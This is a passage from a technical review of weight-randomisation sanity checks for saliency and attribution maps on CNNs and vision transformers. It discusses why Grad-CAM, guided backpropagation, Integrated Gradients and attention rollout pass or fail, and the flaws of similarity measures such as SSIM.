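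Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps after randomisation were about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, so small patches of two different maps can easily look alike.

With shuffled labels, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM map broke into more disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still had positive scores over most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps changed mostly in sign, and the digit stayed visible.

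### How random weights can outline an object

Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving shapes with a network that has one convolution, a ReLU and a final sum. For a single row of pixels, let the filter be $(w_{-1}, w_0, w_1)$ and let $a_i$ be 1 where the filter's output is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{i-k}\,w_k$$

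In an evenly lit area, neighbouring values of $a$ are equal, so the gradient is constant. It changes only near an edge, where some outputs switch on or off. The table shows two arbitrary filters applied to a row of pixels that brightens halfway along.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter (−2, −1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
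| Gradient, filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both gradients mark the edge, although the filters have little in common. The rank correlation between the gradients is 0.77 for absolute values and 0.31 for signed values. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper CNNs, but they prove it only for one layer.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image carry the image's structure into the heatmap more directly. If four pixels have values of 0, 0, 10 and 10, random gradients of (3, −1, 2, −1) and (−2, 4, −1, 3) give products of (0, 0, 20, −10) and (0, 0, −10, 30). The same two pixels are nonzero both times, although their signs and sizes differ.

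In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this multiplication by running the cascade on an Inception network, with ordinary Integrated Gradients and then without the final multiplication by the image. Leaving it out nearly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the map comes from the input image.

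### Why noisy maps pass

A low similarity score can also come from noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse under randomisation than plain gradients, but clearly better when the team replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy and tracked the prediction. Masking tests have faults of their own, so the conflict doesn't show which test is wrong. The formula for SSIM does more to explain it. For patches $p$ and $q$ taken from the same place in two maps,

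$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,\bar p\,\bar q}{k_1 + \bar p^2 + \bar q^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(p,q)}{k_2 + \operatorname{var}(p) + \operatorname{var}(q)}$$

$\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the means of the two patches, "var" is the variance of a patch, "cov" is the covariance between the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. If two noise maps run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $k_2$ has its usual value of 0.0009, the second factor is only 0.01. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would therefore get a near-perfect result.

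Saliency may pass the sanity check partly because the gradient of a ReLU network resembles noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that randomising the weights adds to the noise by making the network's function less smooth, which would lower the similarity between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation even if the underlying evidence had stayed in place.

Rank correlation has the same weakness, since unrelated noise also gives a correlation of zero. As a control, the tester can easily compare the trained network's maps for a photograph and for a copy with a barely visible change. If those maps correlate at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 after randomisation does not show that the maps depend on the weights.

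The measures can also give conflicting results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested its own form of relevance propagation, SplitLRP. The rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. SSIM alone suggests that the maps changed a good deal, but the order of the pixels was almost exactly the same. A change in brightness can produce this mismatch, since multiplying every score by 0.4 leaves the ranks unchanged but lowers SSIM to about 0.48.

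### When the map ought to stay similar

When a cascade starts at the classifier, the early layers keep their trained weights for most of its steps. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part that keeps its weights and $g$ is the randomised part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the logit depend on it, so an accurate map must leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest with five different seeds and found that a lake and a lawn stayed dark in the relevance maps each time. Strongly active channels also tend to keep a large influence on the output, whatever random weights the later layers have.

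Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 at a time and found that all 1,000 logits before and after were significantly correlated. When the randomised layer was one of the last convolutions, the map stayed largely the same. A similar map is the right result for a network whose output has barely changed, so a test that randomises a single layer should report how much both the logits and the map changed.

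Intact layers don't explain the result for guided backpropagation, however, because its maps persisted after all the layers were randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* avoids intact layers by reporting similarity only after reinitialising every convolution and linear layer. It also drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and relies on HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. Even with absolute values, the photograph remains visible in maps from methods that multiply by the image. On a ViT, reinitialising only the convolution and linear layers would also leave the learned position vectors and the class token unchanged, since they aren't part of any linear layer.

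### When the photographs decide the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that digit. Their maps could then be similar and both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore confounds the test, and that ImageNet photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

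Their revised test uses tasks in which the evidence lies in a part of the image that a random network would not be expected to favour. For one task, they paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77 per cent. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, whereas it highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the ImageNet network before fine-tuning. For another task, they deleted half of the digit in some MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation maps again differed clearly from those of a random network.

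So guided backpropagation does respond to learned weights on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to separate methods at all. Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and it doesn't help someone inspecting an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where Adebayo and colleagues got nearly the same guided map from trained and random weights.

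Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a similar dependence on the kind of data. When they randomised the weights of BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the Integrated Gradients scores changed completely, even with the multiplier. They attribute this to summing the scores over each word's vector, where positive and negative values cancel. A heatmap with one score per ViT token involves the same kind of sum, so results for pixel maps on CNNs may not apply to it.

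### Rollout never uses the classifier

Attention Rollout only multiplies attention matrices, so randomising the classifier leaves its map unchanged. Every similarity measure between the original and new maps is therefore 1, even though the predicted class is now arbitrary. This follows from the formula, so no experiment is needed.

Rollout does not depend on the classifier or on the last block's value vectors, output projection or MLP, because nothing after the last attention matrix can affect it. In ViT-B/16, these parts hold about 6.7 million of the network's 87 million weights, or 8 per cent. Randomising the weights from the top down will therefore not change rollout until it reaches the last block's queries and keys. Small random weights there make all the attention scores between tokens close to zero, so attention becomes nearly even and the map changes.

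Rollout therefore fails the sanity check when only the classifier's weights are randomised, but may pass when the whole network's weights are. It can't explain why the network labels an image "boat" rather than "dog", though it could still describe how patches mix before that decision. Gradient-weighted attention methods don't have this limit.

The change would barely affect SSIM in any case unless the tester rescaled the maps. ViT-B/16's rollout scores average about 0.005. If they vary by about 22 per cent around that average, their variance is so small compared with the constant $k_2$ that even two unrelated maps have an SSIM of about 0.997.

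### Image structure in a random transformer

The residual connections carry part of each token past a random block unchanged. Let $x$ be the input to a block, $F$ what the trained block adds and $F'$ what a random block adds. If the three vectors are equally long and unrelated, $x+F$ and $x+F'$ still have a correlation of 0.5. If the random weights are small and $F'$ is a tenth as long as the other two, the correlation rises to 0.70. Without the residual connection, the correlation would be zero. The scale of the random weights can therefore affect the result of the test.

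Swin has no residual connection around patch merging, so randomising the merging matrix changes every channel it outputs. The image keeps its spatial layout, because each merged token still comes from its own 2×2 block. A random matrix with hundreds of outputs also roughly preserves the distances between vectors, so two regions that the earlier layers separated will remain distinct. For the 192 outputs of Swin-T's first merging step, the error in these distances is typically about 5 per cent. The windows and their shifts contain no learned weights, so randomisation doesn't change them.

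The same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM on Swin when only the classifier is random. The features in the 49 cells stay the same, and each cell's score is a randomly weighted sum of its features. Cells with similar features keep similar scores, so the map divides the photograph into much the same regions, but which region lights up is random. A single draw could still highlight the object, so several draws are necessary.

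ResNet-50 may look worse on this test for a reason unrelated to the quality of its maps. It has no normalisation between its last features and the averaging, so cells with strong features tend to get large positive or negative scores from any random classifier. Swin's final layer normalisation removes most of these differences in strength. After randomisation, ResNet-50's maps should therefore stay more similar in absolute value than Swin's, even though unclipped Grad-CAM divides the logit exactly among the cells in both networks.

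Pixel gradients on a ViT have the opposite problem. In the August benchmark, a slight change to the image altered Saliency's map on ViT-B/16 by 2.7 times the map's own magnitude. A map this unstable would change after randomisation even if it did not describe the learned weights.

### Results on transformers

Most published checks on transformers come from the people who designed the method being tested. Liao and colleagues tested their accumulated attention map, DAAM, on DeiT-small. They randomised the linear layers inside the attention modules in stages that ended at blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12, and report that this destroyed the maps. They judged this from example maps, without a similarity score. The classifier and the MLPs kept their trained weights, so the experiment shows only that the maps depend on the attention layers.

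In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built the Hindered Transformer (HiT), a network whose patch tokens never attend to one another. The class token collects information from the patches and skips the MLPs, so the logit is a sum of patch contributions and the heatmap plots those contributions directly. They randomised the layers from the classifier downwards and measured the absolute rank and Pearson correlations with the original map. Both fell below 0.5 once the classifier was random and then levelled off. They interpret the low similarity as a sign that the map shows what the network uses.

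HiT's map divides the logit among the patches for any set of weights, apart from constants that it spreads evenly, so it describes the random network as exactly as the trained one. The similarity that remains at the plateau therefore can't come from an error in the map. Either the two networks use some of the same patches, or the measure gives unrelated maps a positive score. The latter would happen if the team took the absolute value of each correlation, which averages about 0.12 for unrelated maps of 49 independent cells. In both cases, an exact explanation would not reach zero similarity, which supports Binder and colleagues' view that zero is the wrong target.

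This simplicity makes HiT less accurate. The base version classifies 75.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1 per cent for DeiT-B. HiT's result also doesn't apply to heatmaps of ordinary ViTs.

For HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues report a weight-randomisation check in their supplement. The main text gives only its conclusion, that the maps depend on the learned weights and not on the architecture alone. This is plausible, since the rules use the weights at every layer, but the result can't be compared with the others without the scores, the order of randomisation and a noise control.

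No group independent of a method's designers appears to have published a randomisation test of heatmaps on Swin. Such a test would take little compute because it needs no retraining. It could randomise the classifier, each merging matrix and each block separately, and report the changes in both the logits and the map. For Grad-CAM, the comparison should use the 7×7 grid before enlargement, because enlarging the maps makes them smoother and more alike. With only 49 cells, the correlation for a single photograph would vary by about 0.14 by chance, so the test would need many photographs.

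### What a failure and a pass each license

Failing the sanity check counts against a method when randomising the weights changes the logits but not the map, and the comparison keeps the signs. The map then can't be used to inspect the randomised weights. This applies to the whole network for guided backpropagation on an ImageNet CNN, and to the classifier and the end of the last block for rollout. If the logits have barely changed, an accurate method should produce a similar map. If only the absolute values stay similar, as with Integrated Gradients, the remedy is to keep the signs or leave out the multiplication by the image rather than discard the method.

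A method that passes the check is not a fixed image filter, provided that its maps are stable enough that the change isn't just noise. Passing doesn't justify ranking methods by how low their similarity falls, because noise lowers it too, and it doesn't show that a method gave the right pixels high scores. Reversing every score in a method's maps, so that the least important pixels came out brightest, would leave the signed rank correlation between the trained and randomised maps unchanged, so the reversed method would pass whenever the original did.
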